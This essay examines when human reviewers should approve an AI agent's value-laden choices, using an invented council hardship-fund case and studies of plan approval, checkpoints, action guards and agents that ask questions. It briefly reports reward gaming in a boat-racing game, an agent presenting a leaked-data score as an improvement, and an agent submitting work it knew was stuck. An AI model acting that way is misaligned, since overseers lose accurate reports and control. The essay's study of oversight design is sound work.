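# When people should review an AI agent's value choices: before, during or after a long task

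## Long tasks, value-laden choices and three moments of review

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools, without a person directing each one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next, an agent pursues a goal by searching records, running programs, filling in forms and sending messages, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Over several hours, it will make many decisions that its instructions do not cover. Some of these depend on values, such as who should come first or what explanation people deserve. The reviewer is the person with authority to accept, change or refuse the agent's choices. A reviewer can step in before the work starts, at pauses during it, or after it is finished. The timing affects what the reviewer knows and the consequences of refusing a choice.

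*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, treats an agent as a combination of four parts: the model; the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions; the environment in which it acts; and the delegator, the person or institution that sets the objective and gives the agent its authority. Approval gates are part of the harness, so a better model does not by itself improve review. The people the agent's work affects are outside all four parts, and may not have delegated anything to anyone.

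### How long agents now work alone

A long-horizon task is a task of many dependent steps that an agent works on for hours or days. The dependence matters as much as the duration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems in its set of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system, by contrast, is a long-horizon task, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

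OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which covers the use of its Codex agent, says that agents can work independently for "minutes or hours". Daily totals are much larger because people run several agents at once. By June 2026, the heaviest users inside OpenAI, at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. In November, the company reported an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, or 45.6 hours, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over two thirds of the researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running together. These totals therefore don't show how long a single agent ran unattended. They measure activity and are a poor guide to the quality of the work.

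Agents also sometimes need help to finish a task. The Rundown AI reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed the mix of tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

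The hours in those success rates refer to how long a person would need for the task, which is easy to confuse with how long the agent runs. METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure based on human time. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in its suite, mostly by paying people to do the tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. METR states that this is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

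Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures come from press coverage of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). An agent working at four times human speed would finish a forty-hour week's work in ten hours.

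The exact horizon lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found the doubling time stable, but a systematic error in the human timings could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. For the timing of review, though, what a horizon measures matters more than its exact length. Zhu and Cai note that human completion time is a proxy for task complexity and a poor guide to how long an agent can safely go unattended.

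### An invented example: the hardship fund

In this invented case, a city council has £2 million for residents in financial hardship, and 4,000 people apply. The council asks an agent to distribute the money as 1,000 grants of £2,000, so 3,000 applicants will not receive one. The agent takes 40 steps of 15 minutes each, or ten hours in all. The council specifies the number and size of the grants and leaves the rest open. The reviewer is the council officer with authority over the fund.

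| Step | Time elapsed at its start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | The agent decides whether to rank applicants by severity of need or by expected benefit |
| 14 | 3 hours 15 minutes | The agent decides how to treat incomplete applications |
| 27 | 6 hours 30 minutes | The agent decides whether to tell unsuccessful applicants why |
| 34 | 8 hours 15 minutes | Letters go out |
| 38 | 9 hours 15 minutes | Payments start |
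| 40 | 9 hours 45 minutes | The last step begins |

Suppose one applicant has no income and owes £30,000, a debt that £2,000 would barely reduce. Another has a small wage, is £1,800 behind on the rent and will lose the flat without help. Ranking by severity of need puts the first applicant ahead, while ranking by expected benefit puts the second ahead. At step 14, rejecting incomplete forms favours people who are good at filling in forms, while scoring them as they stand risks paying some people who do not qualify. At step 27, giving reasons lets people contest a refusal but commits council staff to answering them.

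The ranking rule connects the steps of this task, because every later comparison between applicants uses it. Reading 4,000 forms would not by itself make the task long in METR's sense, since the council could split them among many workers.

### What makes a choice value-laden

The decisions at steps 3, 14 and 27 are value-laden choices, meaning that the facts and the instructions leave them open and people with different values would make them differently. Many other problems that can arise in ten hours are not of this kind. If the agent reads a monthly income of £900 as £9,000, it has made a factual error, which can be corrected by checking the payslip. If it sets out to send each applicant one letter but sends some of them two, it has made an execution error, because it failed to carry out a sound aim. If nobody has told it whether to deliver the final list as a spreadsheet or a PDF, it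 lacks a preference, which the officer can easily supply. By contrast, two officers could read every application, agree on every fact in them and still disagree about the ranking rule, and no document could show that either of them was wrong.

A choice can have high stakes without being value-laden. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), a policy statement from the AI company Anthropic, describes a user who asks an agent to organise some files. The agent deletes what it takes for duplicates and rebuilds the whole folder structure. The damage could be serious, but the main thing the agent lacked was knowledge of how this user likes files organised.

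Some choices are partly technical and partly value-laden. Suppose the agent finds pairs of applications from the same address with similar names, and must set a threshold for calling them duplicates. The error rate at each threshold is a question of fact. But a low threshold means refusing money to separate households that share a house, and a high one means paying some people twice. How to weigh those two errors against each other is a value-laden choice, even if it appears in the agent's work only as a number in a line of code.

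The second case concerns the file format of the agent's letters. If the agent sends them as PDF attachments, some applicants who rely on screen readers or have no computer may never learn the outcome. The format is a missing preference when it is only a matter of what suits the officer, but it becomes a value-laden choice once it affects who can claim or contest a grant.

### Why people want a say

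Part of the reason is that the agent may lack the authority to make this choice. The council gave it the job of distributing the money, but it is at least doubtful that this included deciding whom hardship relief is for. The applicants did not delegate anything to the agent, which is why Zhu and Cai hold that affected people need their own channels for being notified, contesting decisions and obtaining a remedy.

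Someone also has to answer for the result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who work with software agents. One developer reads and approves every line an agent writes, because colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. An officer who has to answer to a rejected applicant in person is in much the same position.

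Another reason is doubt about the agent's moral judgment. In METR's November tests, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is weak evidence about hardship grants, since scoring an argument differs from ranking families in need. A complaint from another developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed may be more relevant. The developer said that an agent will make an important decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. An agent that did this with incomplete applications would treat similar cases unequally, whichever rule one prefers. Better models may fix these faults, but the other two reasons would remain, because even a consultant with excellent judgment does not get to set the council's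 policy.

### Three moments and two clocks

Ex ante approval means that a reviewer agrees to a plan or a scope of action before the task starts. A checkpoint is a pause during the task for a reviewer to make a decision before the work that depends on it goes ahead. Ex post ratification means that a reviewer accepts the agent's choices after the work that depends on them is finished.

Developers' practice fits this division fairly well, though not exactly. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked about the time before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight. Two mostly come before the work: a priori control, through settings and standing instructions, and co-planning, in which developer and agent draft the approach together. The third is real-time monitoring, in which the developer watches the agent as it runs. Unlike at a checkpoint, the agent carries on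 unless the developer intervenes. The interviewees rarely monitored agents this way. They talked most about the fourth form, post hoc review, which corresponds to the last of the three moments. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they tended to hand over small tasks, so they could review the work much sooner than they could in a ten-hour task.

"Before" and "after" are also ambiguous, because they can refer to the whole task or to a single choice within it. Suppose that at step 20 the agent asks the officer for permission to ring applicants' landlords and confirm their rent arrears. The request comes before the agent calls anyone, but in the middle of the task. The agent made its decision on ranking sixteen steps earlier and its decision on incomplete forms five steps earlier. An officer who agrees to the calls also lets those decisions stand, perhaps without knowing that the agent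 made them.

Existing permission systems mostly ask for approval before individual actions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, its coding agent, can by default read files freely but must ask before it changes code or systems, though users can grant lasting permission for routine work. But an agent can settle on a ranking rule without changing any file, so a system built this way might never ask about it. A council could truthfully report that a person approved every action in advance, even if nobody had considered who should come first. Adding more requests would only partly help, because reviewers scrutinize requests less as they accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

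Before step 1, the officer can see the instructions, the agent's plan if there is one, and whatever the council knows about hardship in the city. The agent has not yet opened the applications, so the officer cannot tell how many are incomplete or which families the two rules would rank differently. The officer can still change any choice, at most by having the plan redrafted, but can review only choices that someone has foreseen. If the plan doesn't cover incomplete applications, for example, the officer has no proposal for handling them to approve or refuse.

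At a checkpoint, the officer can look at real cases. If the agent pauses at the end of step 3, it can show a sample of applications ranked both ways, and the officer can switch rules with little rework because no later work depends on the choice yet. At step 20 the officer can see more, including what happened to the incomplete forms. Switching rules then means redoing part of the work since step 3, and that part grows with commitment, the share of the work done so far that depends on a given choice. The results are still inside the council, though, and the end of step 33 is the officer's last chance to change the list of grants before any applicant hears about it.

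After step 40 the officer can see the full result, including the final list, the letters, the payments and the applicants who would have received a grant under the other rule. A thousand households have read that they will get £2,000, and some may already have spent it. Some of these effects cannot be undone, so the steps that caused them are irreversible actions. The officer can still correct the records, write to the 3,000 with reasons, find extra money for the worst cases or set a different rule for the next fund. But to reverse the choice made at step 3, the council would have to ask people who did nothing wrong to return the money.

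## Approval before the work begins

Approval before the work begins takes two main forms. In plan approval, the reviewer agrees to what the agent will do, usually an ordered list of steps, and the agent needs new approval to depart from it. Scope approval covers the actions the agent may take, the money or time it may spend, and the outcomes it must avoid. Within those limits the agent can take any route, including ones the reviewer never considered.

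*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses both forms. When a user enters a task, the lead agent drafts a plan as steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for a new draft, and the agent starts only once the user accepts the plan. If the lead agent later finds that the plan needs replacing, it must get approval for the new one. The user can also set a scope by listing permitted websites. The agent can move freely among those sites but must ask before visiting any other.

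For the hardship fund, a scope might let the agent read applications and write to applicants, cap spending at £2 million and rule out payments to people who live outside the city. Both ranking rules fit within those limits. The officer could exclude one, but only after realising that the scope should cover ranking. A scope works well for preventing outcomes that people can name in advance, such as overspending, but a plan is more likely to show the officer a choice that nobody had thought to forbid.

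### The case for approving first

Before step 1 the agent has built nothing that depends on the ranking rule, so the officer can reject the rule with little wasted work or time and little harm to others. If the officer strikes out "rank by severity of need", the agent rewrites a few lines, and no family has yet had a letter. The officer can also still pick any rule, including one the agent did not propose, such as a lottery among everyone below a certain income. Because every option is open and refusing is easy, the officer is making the decision rather than putting up with one already made.

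Mozannar and colleagues offer two practical hypotheses about why it should help for users and agents to plan together. First, because an agent may work for minutes or hours, they expect it to be much easier to clear up a misunderstanding beforehand than to correct the result. Second, users know things that the agent does not. In their example, the agent plans to buy a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it and changes the plan.

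The premises hold up well for any choice the officer is actually looking at. Refusal makes 4,000 households wait while the council redrafts, but a short delay matters little compared with ten hours of wasted work. The argument is weaker on two further premises, which it needs but its defenders seldom state. The plan has to bring the choice to the officer's attention, and the officer has to understand what agreeing to it will involve.

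### Why plans leave gaps

The main objection to approving value choices in advance is that no plan foresees all the ones that will come up in a long task. Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. A complete contingent contract would align a hired person's incentives exactly with the employer's aims by fixing what the person receives for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

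Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI. They compared a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions during training. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around targets collecting points without ever finishing the race. The designers had written an incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a mistake.

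The reasons given for why reward functions are incomplete also apply to plans. People cannot think of everything that might happen. Thinking through the possibilities and writing them down also takes effort, and a plan with a rule for every oddity in 4,000 forms might take longer to read than the forms. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly. For example, two officers could both approve the words "severe need" and mean different things by them. Sometimes people leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then.

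This is a strong argument that plan approval isn't enough, but a weaker one against using plan approval at all. It shows that a plan will leave out some choices, but not that it will leave out the important ones. A plan could omit many trivial decisions and still include the ranking rule.

Someone has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Under the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, this authority should go to the party whose decisions on those matters add more to joint profit, which sometimes means selling the firm to the agent. For an AI agent, they take the equivalent to be giving it the true human utility function, meaning everything that the people concerned care about. A council cannot do that. Joint profit is also the wrong test here, because the council has the right to decide whom hardship relief is for even if the AI agent would make the decision more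 productively.

They take a more useful distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole. Formal authority is the right to put one's preferred choice into effect, and real authority is the ability to do so in practice. If an officer approves a plan that leaves out the ranking rule, the officer keeps formal authority over the rule. But the officer does not know there is anything to decide, so real authority passes to the agent.

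### Whether consent covers what the plan left out

Contracts also contain unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room, and who finds a vase in the way. The worker walks around it because law and custom imply a term against breaking things, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. By the same reasoning, consent to a plan covers much that the plan does not mention. An officer who approves "write to all applicants" has also agreed that the agent should keep one applicant's debts out of another applicant's letter.

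Implied terms work when people can predict what their community would accept. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show that this prediction can quickly become difficult, even in their vase example. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Almost by definition, value-laden choices make this kind of prediction difficult. The officer who approved "score and rank the applicants" certainly agreed to some ranking, but it would be hard to infer that they agreed to put expected benefit ahead of severity of need.

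Consent to a scope can also cover choices the officer was never asked about. If the officer tells the agent to settle anything else within the limits as it thinks best, the agent has permission to choose the ranking rule, and the officer is responsible for the result, as a manager is for a deputy's decisions. But the officer has authorised the choice without endorsing it, and might have refused either rule if asked. The officer may also have had no power to delegate this question, for instance because the council reserves it for elected members.

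People who disagree about an implied term can go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need comparable institutions. For the hardship fund, a simpler remedy is for the agent to ask the officer, and it should do so even if the approved plan doesn't cover the question.

### What a plan would show at steps 3, 14 and 27

Suppose the agent's plan includes the lines "score and rank eligible applicants", "process incomplete applications" and "notify all applicants". Each line contains one of the three choices, but none of the choices is presented as a question.

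The choice at step 27, whether to give unsuccessful applicants reasons, comes last in the work but is the easiest to settle in advance. It depends on what the council thinks it owes these applicants and on how many replies its staff can handle, and the officer can judge both before anyone opens an application. But "notify all applicants" looks like clerical work, so the officer may approve it without noticing that it contains a choice.

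An attentive officer could also find the choice at step 3, since the agent must use some rule to rank the applicants. The officer can then decide between need and benefit on principle, but the plan cannot show how much that decision affects who is selected. It matters fairly little if both rules would select 950 of the same people. If they would agree on only 400, the officer is choosing between two quite different groups of households and might want to see some of them first.

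Incomplete applications are harder. Any officer expects some, so the plan can include a rule for them, but a sensible rule depends on why the forms are incomplete. Suppose the agent discovers at step 14 that 600 forms lack the same page because the council's website failed to save it on mobile phones. An officer who approved "reject incomplete applications" before step 1 was probably thinking of people who had not bothered to finish. The rule as worded covers all 600 forms, but the officer never considered a case like this.

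### How well people judge a plan

Even when a plan contains the choice, the reviewer has to notice it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how people work with an agent that writes a plan and then carries it out step by step. Their analysis covers 248 people recruited online and six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the others had to accept it as written. Within each group, about half could approve or correct each action during execution. Three of the six plans had flaws, all in tasks that people had rated as riskier.

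He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a worse one. They expected editing to make people more critical, but it made no overall difference to calibration. About half of the judgments were calibrated in every group, largely because people tended to trust whatever plan they had. Among those who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and group. Participants who could edit did little better on these tasks, although 104 of the 121 changed at least one plan. One participant found planning difficult and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

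Editing helped with one flawed plan and made good plans worse. In the currency task, the agent had put the user's two transactions in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got a correct result without editing the plan, compared with 10% to 13% of people who could edit it. For the three tasks whose plans started with the top score of 5, editing lowered the average score to between 4.3 and 4.8. Taking part in planning also made people less confident in the plan and increased their mental effort.

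Involvement during execution helped somewhat more consistently, though the gain was clear in only one task. On the trip to Japan, the agent often selected an itinerary that did not match the request, even though its plan was correct. Participants who could check each action got a correct result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. Across all six tasks, neither involvement in planning nor involvement during execution reliably improved the results, and the data did not support any of the study's four hypotheses. Even among the 717 cases with a plan of the highest quality, 235 ended in a wrong result.

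The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weak by present standards, so its failures in execution are a poor guide to current agents. The finding about trust may well hold for longer, because it concerns people reading a plausible plan, and better models write plausible plans more easily. How the study applies to values is less clear. The flaws in the plans had correct fixes, and the participants had no special knowledge of the tasks. A council officer knows more about hardship, and is entitled to replace one defensible ranking rule with another even if the agent's draft was sound. But if people overlook mistakes that they could check against the instructions, they may also overlook a choice that no instruction covers.

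Experts with good reason to be careful have similar trouble. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied automation that proposes an action and needs the operator's agreement before carrying it out. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

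In some of the scenarios in Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), the clearance itself was wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In others the clearance was acceptable, but the automation would carry it out in a way the pilot did not want, by doing less than the pilot expected, doing more, or going about the task in an unexpected way.

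Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts and let the automation continue, and time pressure made this worse. They were particularly bad at detecting problems in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) attributes this to pilots' habit of looking at the instruments they expect to change. When a pilot selects a different runway, for example, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent. Pilots do not expect the deletion, so they often do not check for it. Poor displays add to the problem. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the relevant information still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Being suspicious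 does not seem to solve the problem. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that low trust in the automation was associated with missed conflicts, as was high trust in air traffic control.

The line "remove duplicate applications" could mislead the officer in the same way. The officer thinks of a person who applied twice and agrees. If the agent also merges separate households that share an address, it does something the officer didn't expect and had no reason to look for.

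The pilots consented to clearances one at a time, in flight, whereas the officer can spend a day on the plan, so approval before the work begins can remove much of the time pressure. It does less to prevent mistaken expectations, and may make them more likely, because the officer has not yet seen how this agent interprets its instructions.

### Plans that list their own open questions

Supporters of plan approval have a good reply to much of this. The agent could start the plan by asking the officer whether to rank by need or benefit, what to do with incomplete forms, and whether to give reasons, rather than leaving the officer to find these choices in a list of steps. The officer would then have to answer each question, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than approving a line that looks fine.

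*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a review tool for OpenAI's Codex agent that works partly this way. In one research task, the plan specified two measures of success, accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds), but not which mattered more. With the tool, Codex pointed out the gap and asked the user to decide, and the user chose accuracy. Without the tool, Codex did not mention it. The missing priority resembles the one between need and benefit, so the case shows that an agent can catch this kind of omission before starting work. But it was one of five demonstrations, too few to show how often the tool would succeed.

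Sun and colleagues also measured how thoroughly models find missing requirements. They removed 484 requirements from the documents for 100 software tasks and gave eight models the shortened documents together with the finished code. The models had to identify important behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specified. Average scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and on how it received the evidence. Models lost marks for false alarms as well as for gaps they missed. Newer models may do better, but an agent writing a plan has no finished code to inspect, in which somebody has already made every choice. However, the main questions in a grant scheme may be easier to anticipate than the details of a program.

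A list of questions also covers only what the agent recognises as a question. If it treats the threshold for duplicate applications as a technical setting, it will not ask the officer where to set it. Before step 1, it also cannot ask about the page that the website failed to save, because it has not opened the forms yet.

Other questions are hard to answer well this early, even though they are easy to ask. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a trade-off between specifying an agent's behaviour in advance, with incomplete information, and specifying it later, when more is known. The officer would learn little by waiting to decide about reasons in rejection letters. For incomplete applications, the officer's best answer before the work begins may be "ask me when you know how many there are and why they are incomplete". An agent that seeks fresh approval only when it changes the plan might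 never ask, because it can choose a rule for incomplete forms without changing any approved step. To make sure it asks, the officer would have to write a pause at step 14 into the plan.

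## Checkpoints while the work is under way

The officer creates a checkpoint by writing "pause at step 14 and tell me why the forms are incomplete" into the plan, because work on those forms then waits for the officer's decision. A progress message is not a checkpoint if the agent keeps running, since the agent may score the forms before the officer finishes reading. Checkpoints differ in what triggers the pause, and so in who has to notice that a value choice has come up.

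| Trigger | Example in the hardship fund | Who must notice the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule | The agent stops every two hours | The officer, from what the agent presents at the pause |
| A listed type of action | The software stops the agent before it sends any letter | Whoever wrote the list, before the task began |
| A question raised by the agent | The agent stops at step 3 to ask which ranking rule to use | The agent |
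| An interruption by the reviewer | The officer is watching, sees the scoring rule and halts the agent | The officer, while the agent is working |

The main advantage of a scheduled pause is that it happens whether or not anyone has noticed anything. An agent that stops every two hours would first stop at the end of step 8, five steps after it chose the ranking rule. The officer would still have to find the rule in two hours of work, and a summary such as "scored the first 1,500 applications" would not reveal it. The best interval between pauses depends largely on how much time and effort each one takes.

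To interrupt the agent, the officer has to notice the choice and act quickly. If the officer halts the agent at the end of step 6, three steps of work may already depend on the rule. People also often look away. In a study of 12 people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that drafts plans with its users, Mozannar and colleagues found that four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially for errors that had happened while they were not watching.

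### Stopping before certain types of action

Magentic-UI also has a checkpoint based on types of action, which Mozannar and colleagues call an action guard. Every action an agent proposes passes through the guard before the agent carries it out. The developers have given each type of action one of three labels, which determine what happens next:

- If the label is "always irreversible", as for uploading a file, the system shows the action to the user, who approves or disapproves it.
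- If the label is "never irreversible", as for scrolling down a page, the action goes ahead and the user hears nothing about it.
- If the label is "maybe irreversible", as for clicking a button, a separate language model acts as a judge. It reads the proposed action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

The middle label is for actions such as clicking a button, which may open a menu or place an order. For the hardship fund, the developers might label opening an application "never", clicking a button on the payments site "maybe" and sending a letter "always".

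At step 3 the agent writes and saves a few lines of code that score applicants by severity of need. The code changes nothing outside the agent's own files, and the agent could delete it a minute later, so a developer would be right to label this action "never irreversible", and a judge would be right to let it pass. The guard would first stop the agent at step 34, for approval to send the letters. The officer could refuse, but the request would not mention the ranking rule, and the agent would have done thirty more steps of work since choosing it. A better judge would not help, because the guard checks for irreversible actions and choosing the rule is not one.

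Claude Code now has a similar blind spot by default on several subscriptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated check would replace user approval of each action in new sessions on Pro, Max and Team. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Saving a ranking rule in a local file would trigger neither a block nor a request for approval. The announcement also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. Part of the gap may be because plans contain more to disagree with, but it is also consistent with people exercising more judgment over an approach than over a single command.

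A council could also put value-laden choices on the list. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause when its next operation lacks something required, however confident the model is. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus", but the payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason. The agent should ask for whatever is missing instead of filling it in. The paper also proposes that an agent should pause when it cannot confirm the current state of a system, or when nobody has authorised a commitment it is about to make.

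For the hardship fund, the council could build a scoring tool that will not run until the officer has entered a ranking rule. This would stop the agent at step 3 even if it saw no reason to ask. In preliminary tests on 144 scenarios, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. But somebody has to know in advance which fields to make compulsory. A tool designer would probably think of the ranking rule, but would be much less likely to anticipate a page that the council's website failed to save.

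### Reviews before execution and before reporting

Sun and colleagues' October 2026 tool for Codex prompts reviews at particular moments in the work. It uses hooks, small programs that run automatically when a set event occurs. One hook prompts an ambiguity review after Codex reads a plan it intends to execute. Codex checks whether the plan and the user's request settle the objective, the criteria for judging results, the changes it may make and the conditions for accepting the work. If a consequential choice is still open, Codex must ask the user before starting anything that depends on the answer.

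The other hook runs when Codex is about to end its response. If Codex has changed its approach, met a tool failure or recorded a consequential ambiguity, it must do what Sun and colleagues call an adjustment review, which compares what it did with the original plan. A result review then checks whether the evidence supports what Codex is about to report. Codex must do a result review after executing a plan, or once a session has reached 10 tool calls or five minutes of work.

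These thresholds do not stop the work partway through, because the reviews happen only when the agent ends its response. If the agent distributed the whole hardship fund in one response, the review of how it had treated incomplete forms would come after step 40, when the money had gone out. The tool would suit the council better if the agent had to end its response and go through the reviews before sending any letters.

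Codex carries out these reviews on its own work, but it cannot rely on its own summary. A program follows fixed rules, without a language model, to build a graph of messages, actions, tool results and code in which every entry links back to its source. Codex must inspect the relevant evidence before it records an assessment. It still decides what the evidence means and whether to involve the user, so it has to notice the value choice itself.

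Sun and colleagues ran Codex on five research tasks, once with the tool and once without it. In one task, 8 of 80 extra training examples were derived from the data set aside for checking results. Without the tool, Codex presented the higher score as an improvement. With it, Codex found the leak, told the user and kept the original configuration. Three other tasks also raised the question of whether a comparison or test supported Codex's conclusion. Only the fifth, a choice between accuracy and recall, depended on the user's priorities. Without the tool, Codex explained that it had assumed accuracy mattered more, but only in its final response, after it had made the choice.

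Sun and colleagues ran a larger test that comes closer to the problem at step 3. They took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to an agent's decision. They gave eight models the history up to just before the objection and asked each to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the evidence graph, average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the graph than with the raw history, by 0.01 to 0.10.

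In that test, the models could rely on every session containing a decision worth raising. In a further test, only half the sessions did. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed the user's attention, but also 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 had a false alarm rate of only 16%, but caught 54% of the real cases. Kimi K3 fell between them, catching 58% of the real cases with a false alarm rate of 30%. An officer using GPT-5.6 Luna would often be asked unnecessary questions, while one using either of the other models would not be asked about over two fifths of the choices that mattered.

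Sun and colleagues traced these three models' failures on the 100 sessions and found that, in every case, the model had the complete evidence in view but missed its significance. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed the problem.

### Whether agents recognise when to ask

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause rather than assuming. Magentic-UI's developers instead instruct the system to try its other agents before asking the user for help.

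That instruction kept questions rare. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to play a user who had extra information about each task. The system asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, yet it completed 51.9% of all tasks, compared with 30.3% when working alone. Some of the gain came from the simulated user's feedback on plans and from answers it supplied when the system had none. Asking only when stuck makes sense for a broken web page, but an agent following that rule would not ask at step 3, because either ranking rule will run without error.

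In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask questions when they lack something they need. They introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks, for a total of 1,131. The gaps were missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it revealed an answer only when the question targeted one of the gaps. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

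| Model | Database tasks passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Software tasks passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
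| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The models could do most of the tasks, but usually failed to find out what they needed to know. Asking about everything would not have earned a good score either. Trinh and colleagues combine recall, the share of gaps an agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that target a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

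An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its combined score is 14.5%. The models' precision ranged from 26% to 57%.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Models can be trained to do better. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It improved on new tasks of the same kind, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

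One result supports checkpoints over plan approval. Given only the description of a database task, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. Most of the questions worth asking came up only after work began, as the question about the unsaved page would.

These are models from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more. The tasks are also probably easier than value-laden choices, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that each had a single correct resolution and that prevented the agent from completing the task correctly. In the hardship fund, by contrast, the agent can rank by severity of need and finish on time.

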